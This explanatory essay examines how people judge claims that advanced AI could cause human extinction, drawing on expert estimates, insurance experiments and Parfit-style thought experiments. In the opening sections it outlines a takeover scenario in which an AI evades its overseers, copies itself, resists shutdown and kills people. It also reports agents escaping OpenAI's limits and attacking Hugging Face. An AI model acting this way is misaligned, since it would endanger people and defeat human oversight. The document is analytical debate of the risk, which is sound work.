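# How people judge claims that advanced AI could cause human extinction

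## The claim and the terms needed to judge it

Some of the people who build artificial intelligence, and some of the scientists whose work made it possible, think it could kill everyone. The claim is usually about AI that does not exist yet, which would be more capable than people at nearly everything, have goals that differ from theirs, and be impossible to stop. In May 2023 leading researchers signed a one-sentence statement from the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco research group, that put extinction from AI in the same class as pandemics and nuclear war. In September 2026 warnings from researchers at Anthropic, the company that makes the AI model Claude, brought the idea to a mass audience.

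Expertise in AI does not seem to determine whether someone believes this claim. Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award, the highest prize in computing, for their work on the neural networks behind today's systems. Hinton and Bengio are now deeply worried. LeCun is not worried "at all" about AI wiping out humanity, according to *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction* (Forlini, 2026), and he blames recent incidents with runaway AI agents on bad engineering.

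The argument for the claim is roughly that companies will build AI systems that outperform people at almost all intellectual work, possibly because AI takes over the job of improving AI. These systems would pursue goals by setting smaller goals along the way, and some of those subgoals may give an AI a reason to get rid of people, even with no malicious person in charge. Hinton explains this step in Ma (2026), *'Godfather of AI' explains how humanity could end*. The system would evade its overseers, copy itself and resist shutdown. It would then need a physical means of killing people, and Scribner (2026), *Here's how AI could kill us all*, mentions biological and chemical weapons and cyberattacks on vital infrastructure.

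Extinction risk is the chance that every human dies. An existential catastrophe is a wider category that includes extinction and any other permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects, such as a future in which people live on but never regain control of their affairs. The slang term p(doom) means a person's stated probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe, but people use it loosely. Some mean literal extinction, as Scribner notes, and others include the collapse of civilization or the loss of human control over society. The abbreviation "x-risk" also varies in meaning. The mathematician Timothy Gowers uses it strictly for extinction by AI in *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?* (2026), while many other writers use it for existential risk in general.

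### How likely, how bad, and what to do

People on both sides run three questions together: how probable extinction is, how bad it would be, and what anyone should do about it.

In an interview covered by Constantin (2026) in *‘We’re creating alien beings’*, Hinton says you wouldn't get on a bus if you heard it had a 10% chance of crashing. The decision depends on what you give up as well as on the probability. Refusing a bus means a wait at the stop, while halting AI would mean giving up whatever good the technology might have done, so a 10% risk could justify refusing the bus without justifying a halt to AI. The comparison is also too mild, because a bus crash leaves other people alive to build safer buses, and Hinton's point about an AI takeover is that nobody gets a second chance.

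In *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, a sceptical essay from 2023, Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues separate the questions of how bad extinction would be, how likely AI is to cause it, and how much priority the risk deserves. They accept that extinction would be terrible and that a superintelligent AI causing it is not impossible, but they call it extremely unlikely. They argue that attention and money are finite, and that a campaign against rogue superintelligence could draw both away from surveillance, disinformation and the effect of AI on workers. They compare the risk to that of a large asteroid strike, which has happened before and could happen again, but which governments spend little on preventing because the chance is low. Someone who thinks AI is more likely to cause extinction than they do could accept their reasoning about priorities and still reject their conclusion.

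The essay also infers what AI researchers believe from what they do. It argues that if they really thought extinction plausible, they would want to stop all AI research right now. Richards and colleagues suspect that most would not want this, and infer that at some level those researchers regard extinction as remote. Evan Hubinger does not fit this inference well. He leads work at Anthropic on alignment, which means getting AI systems to have the goals their makers intend. According to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026), he puts the odds of human extinction within the next decade above 10%, yet he works for a company that builds these systems. A person can think the odds are high and still keep building, perhaps because he expects less careful rivals to build the same thing if he stops.

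### Probabilities without a track record

A subjective probability is a number for how strongly someone believes something, such as a doctor's 70% confidence in a diagnosis. A measured frequency comes from counting cases. *List of p(doom) values*, published by PauseAI, a group that campaigns to halt AI development, ranks both kinds of number together. It lists the estimate of Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, next to the odds of dying from one trigger pull in Russian roulette, and LeCun's just above a year's risk of a shark attack. The roulette odds come from counting chambers and the shark odds from counting attacks, but Amodei's and LeCun's estimates are subjective because they had no cases to count.

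A base rate is how often something has happened among comparable past cases. If one in five restaurants on a street has closed within a year of opening, 20% is a reasonable first guess at the next one's chance of doing the same. Someone who guesses this way is taking the outside view, which means judging a case by how similar cases have usually turned out. The new restaurant's owner, who has hired a good chef and signed a cheap lease, is probably taking the inside view and judging the restaurant by its own details.

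The step-by-step argument for extinction is an inside-view argument. Richards and colleagues answer it partly with another inside-view argument. They argue that an AI that wanted to do without people would first need mines, power plants, chip factories and shipping that all run without them, and no such economy exists. Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, prefers the outside view and applies it to Hinton. "All of his predictions have been wrong," he said in September 2026, in remarks that Constantin quotes. Hinton also has an outside-view reply. A few years ago, people dismissed the idea of rogue AI agents that learn to talk to each other as science fiction, and since then agents that escaped OpenAI's limits have attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

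Anyone who takes the outside view has to choose which past cases count as comparable, and the conclusion depends mostly on that choice. The base rate of human extinction is zero among technologies that people once feared would end the world, but humans have wiped out many of the less intelligent species they met. Richards and colleagues think the comparison with other species rests on a mistake about what causes extinctions. They point out that the spread of plants in the Late Devonian changed the atmosphere and so helped to kill off three-quarters of all species, many of which were presumably more intelligent than plants. They argue that one species wipes out another by competing for resources, hunting or altering the environment, and that none of these applies to AI "as it stands". That qualification greatly weakens their argument, because the people who give the warning are mostly talking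 about future AI.

Expected value is the sum of each outcome's value multiplied by its probability. A lottery ticket with a 1% chance of paying $500, and otherwise worthless, has an expected value of $5. Gowers applies the same arithmetic to mathematicians who turn to AI safety. Suppose their research lowers the probability of extinction by 0.1 percentage points. With about 8.2 billion people alive, the expected number of lives saved is

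0.001 × 8,200,000,000 = 8,200,000.

Richards and colleagues distrust this way of ranking problems. They say that if extinction is counted as infinitely bad, any probability above zero makes it outweigh everything else. They see the same problem in Pascal's wager, the argument that the threat of eternal damnation makes belief in God the rational bet. The objection doesn't apply to Gowers' calculation, which contains no infinity. The weakness of his calculation is the 0.1, which he offers only as a supposition. Nobody has measured how much a mathematician's research changes the odds of extinction, and it is hard to see how anyone would.

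The odds themselves have the same problem. Philip Tetlock, a psychologist who studies forecasting, made vague experts accountable by tying each forecast to something measurable, setting a deadline and waiting. *The problem with P(doom)* (Harford, 2026) calls this "not wholly satisfactory as a tactic" when the forecast is the death of all humans. Extinction can happen only once, so no one can check the odds against how often it happens. *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes* (Gold, 2026) adds that no established field has a record of predicting such an event. Humanity's survival so far is also weaker evidence of safety than it looks, because anyone able to look back would see that humanity had survived, whether its survival had been nearly certain or a lucky escape.

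Waiting would not help much either, because survival would be only weak evidence and extinction would leave nobody to compare the forecasts. If one forecaster gives extinction within ten years a 10% chance and another gives it 0.01%, the first gives survival a 90% chance and the second gives it 99.99%. Surviving the ten years would therefore favour the second forecaster by a ratio of 99.99 to 90, or about 1.1 to 1.

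Forecasters can practise on smaller disasters. Tetlock is part of the Automatic AI Risks Outlook project, in which AI forecasters estimate the chance that AI will cause losses ranging from a billion pounds or a thousand lives up to a tenth of the world's population. People will be able to observe the smaller losses, and Harford thinks those might help people understand the larger ones. It is unclear how much, because an accident that kills a thousand people and a takeover that kills everyone may have quite different causes, and skill at predicting one may not carry over to the other.

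### The spread of estimates

There is no scientific way to determine the odds of AI killing off humanity, as Scribner says, and many critics conclude that estimates of them mean little. Prominent people still give them. These are some of the best-known estimates as of late 2026, with the event and period each one covers.

| Who | Estimate | Of what | By when | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yann LeCun, founder of AMI Labs | "a lot less likely than a nuclear Holocaust" | p(doom), not defined | no period | Scribner |
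| Evan Hubinger, Anthropic | above 10% | human extinction | within a decade | Axios |
| Geoffrey Hinton, Nobel laureate | 10–20% | AI wipes out humanity | "coming decades" | Constantin |
| Elon Musk, head of Tesla and SpaceX | around 20% | p(doom), not defined | no period | Scribner |
| Dario Amodei, Anthropic | 25% | things go "really, really badly" | no period | Axios |
| Roman Yampolskiy, AI safety scientist | 99.99% | p(doom), not defined | no period | Scribner |

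Only Hubinger's estimate has both a clear event and a firm deadline. Amodei's 25% is for an outcome that might not involve any deaths (Scribner gives his range as 10–25%, for a "catastrophic outcome"). Yampolskiy's figure is hard to interpret because it has no time period. Even a steady risk of 1% a year adds up to more than 99.99% after a little over nine centuries, though he may well mean something much sooner. LeCun compares the risk with that of nuclear war, so his estimate depends on how likely he thinks nuclear war is. PauseAI reports that he called doom less likely than an asteroid, which is a far stronger claim, since the last impact known to have caused a mass extinction was 66 million years ago.

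Hinton's usual estimate has stayed fairly steady, but the event it refers to has changed. In 2024 he put the existential threat at more than 50%, in a remark quoted in If Anyone Builds It's *AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios*. That was his own view; he usually gives a lower range, 10–20%, to allow for colleagues who think the danger is smaller. In Fortune's *‘Godfather of AI’ says AI is like a cute tiger cub*, that range is the chance that AI systems take over, which people might conceivably survive, and he calls it a "wild guess". Digital Watch's *Are we creating alien beings?* reports that in July 2025 he gave a 20% chance of catastrophic harm to humanity within 20 years. By autumn 2026, Axios and Constantin were both reporting 10–20% as his estimate for extinction.

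He now also expects the danger sooner. In September 2026, responding to the warning that AI could kill everyone within ten years, he told the BBC that a 10% chance was "not unreasonable". A Chinese account of that interview, 凤凰网's *AI教父”辛顿：AI灾难越来越近，10%概率灭掉人类不是危言耸听* (2026), reports him adding that it would be foolish to answer 1%. It also reports that he used to expect the danger in 30 to 50 years, then in 10 to 20, and now perhaps in ten or less.

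Some estimates are also conditional. Paul Christiano, who once led alignment work at OpenAI and joined its board in September 2026, expects people to lose control of superintelligence permanently if companies build it without better alignment, and says that most people could then die. He has also given unconditional estimates. PauseAI lists an earlier p(doom) of his, and Chivers (2026), in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*, quotes him as saying in September 2026 that he now saw a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control very soon. A person's conditional estimate can be much higher than their overall one, because the companies might stop or solve the alignment problem first. *Published p(doom) estimates, grouped by epistemic position*, which compares such figures, warns readers about this difference and about the shifting periods and definitions.

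It is risky to describe extinction by AI as a "low-probability" event, as writers on the subject often do, because the description takes a side. Many who give the warning put the probability at 10% or more, and Gowers remarks that in some circles a 30% chance within five years is not an extreme position. Many who dismiss the warning put it far below 1%. The AI forecasters in Tetlock's project fall in between, with less than 0.5% by 2030 and less than 5% by 2050. But their forecasts are for AI killing roughly a billion people. Extinction is only one way that could happen, so their figure for extinction must be lower. Hubinger's figure is more than twice their 2050 figure, even though it is for a worse event and a shorter period.

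The estimated probability of extinction also affects which arguments are relevant. The comparison to Pascal's wager is an objection to people who accept that the chance is minute but want to act on it anyway. Hinton and Hubinger do not accept that the chance is minute. At 10%, the ordinary caution that keeps people off a dangerous bus is enough to make their case worth hearing, so a critic has to show that the estimate is wrong.

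## Insurance experiments on rare losses

Two people can accept the same small probability of a loss but disagree about how much to pay to avoid it. Economists and psychologists have studied this mostly through insurance, because the most that someone will pay for a policy shows how seriously they take the loss. Behaviour outside the laboratory was already puzzling, because many American homeowners turned down flood insurance even when the government subsidised it, yet many people put very high values on avoiding hazardous waste, which posed a smaller risk than the floods.

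The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) funded *Risk Communication for Superfund Sites* (McClelland, Schulze and colleagues, 1987), a report on hazardous waste. According to EPA's summary, McClelland and colleagues believed that people don't behave rationally about low-probability risks, no matter how well they understand them.

### Two groups at 1%

In 1993 three members of that team, Gary McClelland, William Schulze and Don Coursey, published two experiments with real money. Participants faced a possible loss and bid for insurance against it over many rounds, so they had a chance to learn. They bid in a Vickrey auction, where the winners pay a price set by a losing bid instead of their own. A participant's best bid in such an auction is the most they would be willing to pay, because bidding less can only lose them a policy they wanted and bidding more can only make them overpay.

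In the first experiment the loss was always $4, and its probability ranged from 0.01 to 0.9. Average bids were close to the expected loss at every probability except 0.01, where the expected loss was 4 cents. At that probability the bids fell into two groups, with some people bidding zero and others far more than 4 cents.

In the second experiment, the researchers kept the probability at 0.01 but raised the loss to $40, which increased the expected loss from four cents to 40 cents. The same two groups appeared and persisted over 50 rounds. This makes it less likely that people bid zero in the first experiment only because four cents was too little to bother with.

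Fifty rounds is too few to learn much from experience about a loss this rare. At a 1% chance of loss per round, the chance of getting through all 50 without a loss is 0.99^50, or about 61%. Most people who bid nothing would therefore have seen no reason to change their minds. High bids persisted, even though most people who made them would have paid repeatedly for protection they never needed.

Schade, Kunreuther and Kaas (2002), in *Low-probability insurance decisions*, found the same pattern with much more money at stake. Some participants paid nothing for cover and others paid far too much.

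The usual explanation of the zero bids is that people treat a small enough probability as if it were zero. *High Stakes Decision Making* says such people assume the event will not happen to them. In a more formal version, each person has a threshold level of concern, a probability below which they ignore a risk. Robinson and Botzen (2018), in *The impact of regret and worry on the threshold level of concern*, looked for these thresholds among 1,041 Dutch homeowners. They asked each homeowner how much they would pay at most to insure against €60,000 of flood damage, at nine probabilities rising from 1 in 10,000 to 95%.

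At 1 in 10,000, the expected loss is €6. Of the 1,041 homeowners, 258, about a quarter, offered nothing for insurance at that probability. Most of these began to pay as the flood became more likely, as the threshold idea predicts, including 131 who did so once the chance reached 1 in 1,000. But 59 people offered nothing even when the chance was 95%, so neglect of small probabilities can't explain their answers. Perhaps they disliked insurance or didn't read the questions. Some inattention seems likely, since nearly half of the remaining participants offered less, at least once, for a more probable flood. A bid of zero may therefore reflect a threshold, but it isn't enough to show that there is one.

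### Naming a price or answering yes or no

*Buying Insurance for Disaster-Type Risks* (Ganderton, Brookshire and colleagues, 2000) reports more orderly behaviour in a series of experiments on unlikely, large losses. Participants bought insurance more often when the loss was more probable or larger, and when the insurance was cheaper. They did so even for rare losses, where people's choices usually depart from standard economic theory.

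McClelland's bidders named their own price, while Ganderton's participants decided whether to buy at a price the experimenters had set. Ganderton's method makes it easy to miss a group who would pay nothing, because they and people who would pay just under the asking price both refuse. But a clean split between that group and people willing to pay more should make the number of buyers fairly insensitive to price across the gap between them. Ganderton and colleagues found that price did matter, which counts somewhat against a split among their participants.

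Morone and Ozdemir (2012), in *Black swan protection*, ran an insurance experiment with 96 students in the German city of Jena. The students first earned money by choosing between lotteries, then faced a 1% or 0.5% chance of losing all or half of it. Half of the students named the most they would pay for insurance, and the other half said whether they would buy it at a price equal to the expected loss.

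The students who named a price hardly responded to the probability. They offered an average of 135.7 units of the experiment's currency to protect everything they had earned when the chance of losing it was 1%, and 131.3 units when it was 0.5%. Halving the probability lowered their offers by only 3%, while halving the loss lowered them by 22%. Those who faced a 1% chance of losing 500 units offered an average of 179 units, although their expected loss was 5 units. Morone and Ozdemir conclude that the probability was what mattered to the students who answered yes or no.

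The very high offers call for some caution because the computer drew the selling price at random from anywhere between zero and the student's full earnings, which may have made large offers seem normal. In addition, 500 units were worth only €10 for all but three randomly chosen students. Still, the comparison suggests that part of the disagreement between the 1993 and 2000 results comes from the form of the question. People may think mainly about the money they could lose when they have to name a sum, and mainly about the odds when they have to accept or refuse a bet.

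### The probability weighting formula

Prospect theory, which the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky proposed in 1979, offers an explanation for the high bids. According to the theory, people choose as if stated probabilities were larger or smaller than they are, which is called probability weighting. In the words of *Rediscovering Risk*, the weighting function captures "the way the decision maker uses the stated probability". A weight differs from a belief, since someone can know that a chance is 1% and still choose as if it were larger.

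In 1992 Tversky and Kahneman gave the weighting function this formula:

w(p) = p^g / (p^g + (1 − p)^g)^(1/g)

Here p is the stated probability, w(p) is its weight in the choice, and g is a number estimated from people's choices. If g were 1, every weight would equal its probability. For losses, the estimate of g was 0.69.

For a probability of 1%, the top of the fraction is 0.01^0.69, which is about 0.0417. The sum inside the brackets is 0.0417 + 0.99^0.69, or about 1.0348, and raising it to the power 1/0.69 gives about 1.0508. So

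w(0.01) = 0.0417 / 1.0508 ≈ 0.040.

The formula therefore predicts that people will act as if a 1% chance were about 4%. If they value money in proportion to the amount, they would pay about $1.60 to avoid a 1% chance of losing $40, which is four times the expected loss of $0.40. The formula reduces the weight of high probabilities, so a 90% chance counts as about 77%.

For a probability of one in a million, the denominator is almost exactly 1, so the weight is about 0.000001^0.69, or 72 in a million. The exaggeration has grown from four times to about 72 times, and it keeps growing as the probability shrinks.

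This is why the formula can't account for people who pay nothing. It gives every small probability a weight larger than the probability itself, and it gives zero weight only to a probability of zero. Someone who bids nothing to insure against a 1% chance of losing $40 behaves as if the weight were zero, or very close to it, and no choice of g that overweights small probabilities will produce that. The 1979 version of prospect theory allowed for people who ignore very unlikely events before weighing anything, but the 1992 formula does not.

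al-Nowaihi and Dhami (2009), in *Insurance and Probability Weighting Functions*, followed the problem to its limit. They showed that the standard weighting functions imply that people will insure fully against any loss that is rare enough, even if the policy is overpriced and carries a fixed fee. Real people tend to do the opposite. They proposed a different function, which raises the weight of low probabilities but lets extremely low ones drop out. That fits the evidence better, although one curve still gives each probability only one weight. To get both zero bids and very high bids at 1%, different people would need different curves.

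In *Probability weighting and insurance demand in a unified framework*, Jaspersen, Peter and Ragin (2022) reached a similar conclusion for a wider range of insurance decisions. They found that probability weighting can explain why people buy too much insurance against modest risks, but not why they buy too little against rare and severe ones.

The formula can also match the average bid without describing any individual bidder. Suppose half of the bidders in the $40 experiment had bid nothing and the other half had bid $3.20. The average would have been $1.60, as the formula predicts, but nobody would have bid close to that amount.

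### Worry and vague probabilities

In the 2002 experiment, Schade and colleagues found that whether participants paid nothing for insurance or paid too much depended on how concerned they were about the situation, and had no relation to how probable they judged the loss to be.

*Protecting Against Low-Probability Disasters* (Schade, Kunreuther and Koellinger, 2012) reports an insurance experiment with large sums in which some participants learned the exact probability of a loss and others got only an ambiguous one. Many people in both conditions paid nothing, but fewer did so when the probability was ambiguous, and those who did pay offered more. In that condition, worry influenced how much people would pay much more than their own estimates of the probability did. When the researchers made the ambiguous probability a thousand times larger, people's offers hardly changed.

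Probability weighting predicts that the offers should have risen much more than they did. For small probabilities, the weight is roughly p^0.69, so a thousandfold increase in p should multiply the weight by about 1000^0.69, or nearly 120.

The payments may depend on probability as well as emotion. Baron, Hershey and Kunreuther (2002), in *Determinants of priority for risk reduction*, asked experts and nonexperts about a range of risks. They too found that people who worried more wanted more action, but the worry depended largely on how probable people thought the risk was. Experts gave lower probabilities than nonexperts. So people's worry may already contain a rough judgement of probability that they express poorly when asked for a number. It is also possible that people first decide to pay a lot and then describe themselves as worried.

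Worry explains little in some studies. Robinson and Botzen found that Dutch homeowners who worried about flooding, or who expected to regret being uninsured, started paying for insurance at lower flood probabilities. But the two feelings together accounted for only about 2% of the variation in these thresholds, or about 4% when Robinson and Botzen left out everyone who had offered less for insurance against a more probable flood. Education made no difference to the thresholds.

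A much larger study supports the finding about ambiguity. In *Uncertainty and the Demand for Insurance*, Gandhi, Samek and Serrano-Padial (2021) surveyed more than 4,000 people representative of the US population. Each participant owned an imaginary machine that would pay them $5 unless it broke. Sometimes they learned the exact chance of a breakdown, such as 5%, and sometimes only a range around it, such as 3% to 7%. They would pay more for insurance when they had only the range. At low probabilities, the extra amount could be as large as the expected loss.

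The people who paid the most above the expected loss when they knew the exact probability tended to add the least when they did not know it. Dislike of risk and dislike of uncertainty about the risk therefore seem to be different traits. But this survey used small stakes, and its lowest average probability was 2%, so it provides little evidence about very rare disasters.

### Making a small probability meaningful

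One reason people may overlook a thousandfold change is that most of us have no feeling for the difference between very small probabilities, such as 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 100 million. In *Making Low Probabilities Useful*, Kunreuther, Novemsky and Kahneman (2001) told people the chance of a serious accident at a chemical plant and tested whether they could tell safer plants from more dangerous ones. They also compared the plant's risk with other risks, such as dying in a car accident.

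People needed a good deal of context to judge differences between low probabilities. Kunreuther and colleagues concluded that people need, in particular, comparison scenarios at known points on the probability scale, which evoke their own feelings about risk. The researchers connect this with evaluability, the idea that some facts are hard to judge without a comparison. For example, a buyer told that a diamond weighs 0.7 carats may not know whether that is big until they see it beside another one.

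A different approach is to state the risk over a longer period. If a flood has probability p each year and the years are independent, the chance of at least one flood in n years is

1 − (1 − p)^n.

A 1% chance of a loss each year comes to a 26% chance of at least one loss over the 30 years of a typical mortgage. Robinson and Botzen describe earlier studies in which restating a risk over a longer period changed how people responded. People were more willing to wear seat belts when they saw the risk of an accident over a lifetime of 40,000 trips instead of a single trip. They also rated a 33% chance of a flood within 40 years as riskier than a 1% chance within one year, though the two are equivalent.

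Shereen Chaudhry, Michael Hand and Howard Kunreuther tested in 2020 whether stating a risk over a longer period also changes choices that cost money, and whether the effect lasts. In six online experiments, participants chose between paying a small premium and taking a 1% chance of losing much more. In five of the experiments, they chose 15 times and found out after each round whether the loss had happened. People who saw the risk added up over a longer period bought more protection. They kept doing so as the rounds went by, although the researchers had suspected that the feedback might lead people to ignore the stated probability.

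Restating a risk in this way increases both the probability and the period. Chaudhry and her colleagues separated the two and found that the larger probability accounted for most of the effect. A 26% chance over 200 years, or about 0.15% a year, is a much smaller danger than a 26% chance over 30 years, but someone who attends only to the 26% will treat them alike. Participants partly allowed for the period, since a given probability influenced them less when the period was longer.

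### Learning a risk from experience

Participants in most insurance experiments read the probability of a loss. Outside the laboratory, people often learn about a risk from experience. In 2004 the psychologist Ralph Hertwig and colleagues compared these two ways of learning. Some of their participants read a description of each gamble that included its probabilities. Others did not see the probabilities but could sample outcomes from each gamble as many times as they liked before choosing one. The people who read descriptions chose as if rare outcomes were more likely than they were, while those who sampled chose as if rare outcomes were less likely than they were.

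Chance differences in what people experience explain part of the split in 1993. If people each draw 20 times from a gamble with a 1% chance of a loss, about 82% of them will never see the loss, and the gamble will look safe to them. The other 18% will see at least one loss in 20 draws, so the loss will look at least five times as common to them as it is. Experience alone can therefore produce a large group that underestimates a rare risk and a small group that overestimates it. It can't be the whole explanation, though, because Schade and colleagues found both groups even among people who knew the exact probabilities.

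In real life, people can also have both experience and a description of the same risk. A family that has lived by a river for 20 dry years may read an official notice that the chance of a flood is 1% a year. The notice is probably better evidence, but the family's own experience is easier to believe.

### Applying this to human extinction

These experiments give reason to be cautious about inferring people's beliefs from their actions, as Richards and colleagues did with AI researchers. Participants who knew the exact chance of a loss still often paid nothing to insure against it. Similarly, a researcher could sincerely put the chance of extinction at 1% and act as if it were zero. Someone who wants drastic action may also have the same estimate as a colleague who wants none, but worry about it more.

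The experiments explain much less about people who disagree on the probability itself. The experimenters set the odds, so participants could not argue that a 1% chance of loss was really one in a billion. Yann LeCun and Geoffrey Hinton disagree in this way about the probability of extinction. Hinton's figure is also well above the range of probabilities in which the two groups appeared. In the 1993 experiment with a $4 loss, average bids were close to the expected loss at every probability above 1%. If the same held for extinction, and everyone accepted a 10% chance of it, most people should agree that it was worth paying a lot to prevent. Their disagreement suggests that many do not accept the 10% figure, though a game with a $4 loss is a weak guide to how people would respond to the death of everyone.

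The experimenters could also tell who was paying too much, because they knew that a 1% chance of losing $40 costs 40 cents on average. Nobody has a figure like that for AI. You can't say that sceptics are ignoring a risk below their threshold of concern, or that worried people are overreacting, without assuming an answer to the disputed question of whether the risk is big enough to deserve attention.

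The finding that ambiguous odds make people more willing to pay for protection may not hold for extinction from AI, even though its odds are highly ambiguous. Everyone in those experiments knew that the loss could happen, and Gandhi's participants also knew the range that the probability lay in. With AI, there is no agreed probability, and people can take that to mean there is no real risk.

Restating the risk over a different period is hard to justify for AI. Evan Hubinger puts the risk above 10% within a decade. A 10% chance spread evenly over ten years is about 1% a year, or roughly 1 in 35,000 a day, which many people would ignore. The conversion is reasonable for floods because one year is much like the next. But the danger from AI may be concentrated in the few years when systems first overtake people, in which case neither the daily figure nor a total for the next century would mean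 much. Comparisons with other risks have a similar weakness. PauseAI's list, which includes shark attacks and Russian roulette, provides the kind of reference points that Kunreuther and colleagues recommend. Engineers can estimate where a chemical plant belongs on such a scale, but people are still arguing about where AI belongs.

People can only read or hear about human extinction, and Hertwig's results suggest that they give too much weight to risks that are described to them. But most people have also seen many predicted apocalypses fail to happen, which may lead them to give the risk less weight. The experiments do not show which influence is stronger.

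Insurance pays out after a loss, but after extinction there would be nobody to pay, so money could only go towards prevention. Bidders in the laboratory could also act on their own view of the risk, and those who thought insurance was a waste kept their money. A halt to AI development would apply to everyone, including people who would pay nothing to reduce the risk.

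## Two thought experiments about losing everyone

Participants in the insurance experiments knew how large the loss would be, but people who argue about extinction often disagree about that too, especially when they compare the death of everyone with the death of nearly everyone.

### Parfit's comparison

In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the British philosopher Derek Parfit compared peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of the world's population, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. He asked which step is worse, from peace to 99% dead or from 99% dead to everyone dead. He expected most people to pick the first step, but he thought the second was far worse.

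If only the number of deaths mattered, most people would be right. A war that killed 99% of the 8.2 billion people alive today would kill about 8.1 billion, and killing the rest would add only 82 million. But Parfit was also thinking of the future that extinction would prevent. Civilisation is a few thousand years old and the Earth may stay habitable for another billion, so if survivors rebuilt, nearly all of human history could still be ahead of them.

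In *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019) quote the philosopher Nick Bostrom's estimate, which he considers conservative, that humanity's future could hold at least 10^16 lives of normal length. That is over a million times today's population. If each of those lives counts as much as a present one, the last step is over a million times worse than the step from peace.

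This calculation assumes that the survivors could rebuild. If the war that kills 99% also makes recovery impossible, killing the remaining 1% takes away little more than their own lives. The calculation also assumes that a life that never begins is a loss, which many people doubt. When Schubert and colleagues asked 183 Americans whether the world gets better if a happy person comes into existence, the average answer was 4.45 on a seven-point scale, close to the midpoint of 4.

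But you can find the last step terrible without counting unborn people. Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2026), in *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*, asked Americans why extinction would be bad. The reasons they endorsed most strongly included the loss of all human progress, a duty to protect future generations, and the pain of the people who would die.

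### Testing Parfit's guess about most people

Schubert and colleagues put a modified version of the comparison to 1,251 British participants. They replaced "peace" with "no catastrophe", because peace has pleasant associations, and left the cause of the deaths open. They also lowered the 99% to 80%, to make recovery more plausible. Participants first ranked the three outcomes. Those who put no catastrophe first and extinction last then said which difference in badness was greater.

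Only 23% of the people who answered this plain version chose the last step, so Parfit was right about most people. Other participants saw one of four altered versions. In the first, the victims were zebras, and in the second, the catastrophe sterilized people without killing anyone. The third added a reminder to consider the long-term consequences. In the fourth, participants read that humanity would have a very long future, "better than today in every conceivable way", unless it went extinct. The researchers then repeated the experiment with 855 Americans, and ran the plain and good-future versions with 196 Oxford students and 71 people who considered reducing existential risk the most important cause.

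This is the share in each group who thought the last step was the worse one:

| Version | British public | US public | Oxford students | People devoted to reducing existential risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 23% | 19% | 37% | 86% |
| Zebras | 44% | 35% | not asked | not asked |
| Sterility | 47% | 29% | not asked | not asked |
| Long-term reminder | 50% | 39% | not asked | not asked |
| Very good future | 77% | 67% | 77% | 95% |

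These percentages leave out everyone who ranked the outcomes in another order, including a third of the Oxford students who saw the plain version. The pattern holds when they are included. Among all British participants, the share is 19% for the plain version, 39% with the reminder and 67% with the good future.

Schubert and colleagues think people who read the plain version focus on the immediate deaths because they feel strongly for the victims. The zebra result fits this well, since people seem to think about the species when the victims are zebras and about individuals when they are human. The sterility result is weaker support, because the rise among Americans was small enough to be due to chance.

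The reminder is harder to interpret because participants who saw it also read that humanity could recover from a catastrophe that killed 80% of people. Schubert and colleagues conclude that people neglect the long-term consequences unless someone points them out. But some people who saw the plain version may have thought about the future and assumed that civilisation would never recover, in which case the reminder would have given them new information.

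The 77% figure for the good future depends on promising people such a future, which nobody can do. The 183 Americans expected the future to be roughly as good as the present, so the answers to the reminder are probably a better guide to what people would say after thinking about their own expectations. Those answers suggest that the public is about evenly split or leans somewhat towards the view Parfit attributed to most people.

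Among people devoted to reducing existential risk, 86% agreed with Parfit without any prompting, although that figure comes from only 28 people. This belief may have led them to the cause, or many of them could have met Parfit's argument after they joined. The researchers recruited them through groups concerned with existential risk and the newsletter of effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, where they could have come across the argument.

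Two people who agree on the odds of extinction from AI will set very different priorities if one thinks extinction is slightly worse than a war that kills 80% of humanity and the other thinks it is a million times worse.

### Scope insensitivity

The number of victims often has little effect on how much people care, which psychologists call scope insensitivity. In the best-known study, from the early 1990s, William Desvousges and colleagues asked separate groups what they would pay for nets to stop migratory birds from drowning in ponds of waste oil. The average answer was $80 to save 2,000 birds, $78 to save 20,000 and $88 to save 200,000.

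Later research has found less stark results. Critics pointed out that the questionnaire also described the birds as a share of the whole population, and that even 200,000 birds were only about 2% of it. In a 1997 review of surveys that had tested for the effect, the economist Richard Carson found that in a large majority, people were willing to pay more for larger benefits. But a survey could meet that standard even if people would pay only 10% more to save a hundred times as many birds. It seems unusual for people to ignore the numbers completely or for their concern to grow in proportion to them.

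Coleman and colleagues tried to make the scale of extinction clearer to 1,000 Americans. They asked how likely extinction this century would have to be before reducing the risk should be society's highest priority. The median answer was 20%. Another group first answered the same question about a risk that would kill everyone in a city of one million, and their median for extinction was 9.5%. The world has about 8,200 times as many people as that city, and thinking about the city first helped people notice the difference in scale. But it made no detectable difference to how they would divide resources between preventing extinction and improving things like healthcare and education.

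In another experiment, participants took a 10–15 minute lesson in expected value. The lesson lowered their median estimate of the chance of extinction from 12% to 5%, but it did not change their priorities either. Coleman and colleagues suspect that people's priorities are fairly fixed and depend little on the probabilities they state.

Most people in these surveys regarded extinction as more than a remote possibility. The median American put the chance of it this century, from any cause, at 5%, and the median Chinese participant at 15%. But the median American thought the chance would have to be 30% before preventing extinction became the top priority, and the median Chinese participant thought 40%. In a separate American survey, participants ranked preventing extinction sixth out of eight issues, just below law and order and just above transport.

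### Pascal's mugging

Very large stakes also cause trouble for people who do take the numbers seriously. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer who has warned about AI for more than two decades, described the problem in a 2007 blog post, *Pascal’s Mugging*. In the post, a stranger demands five dollars and says that otherwise he will use magic powers to simulate and kill 3^^^^3 people.

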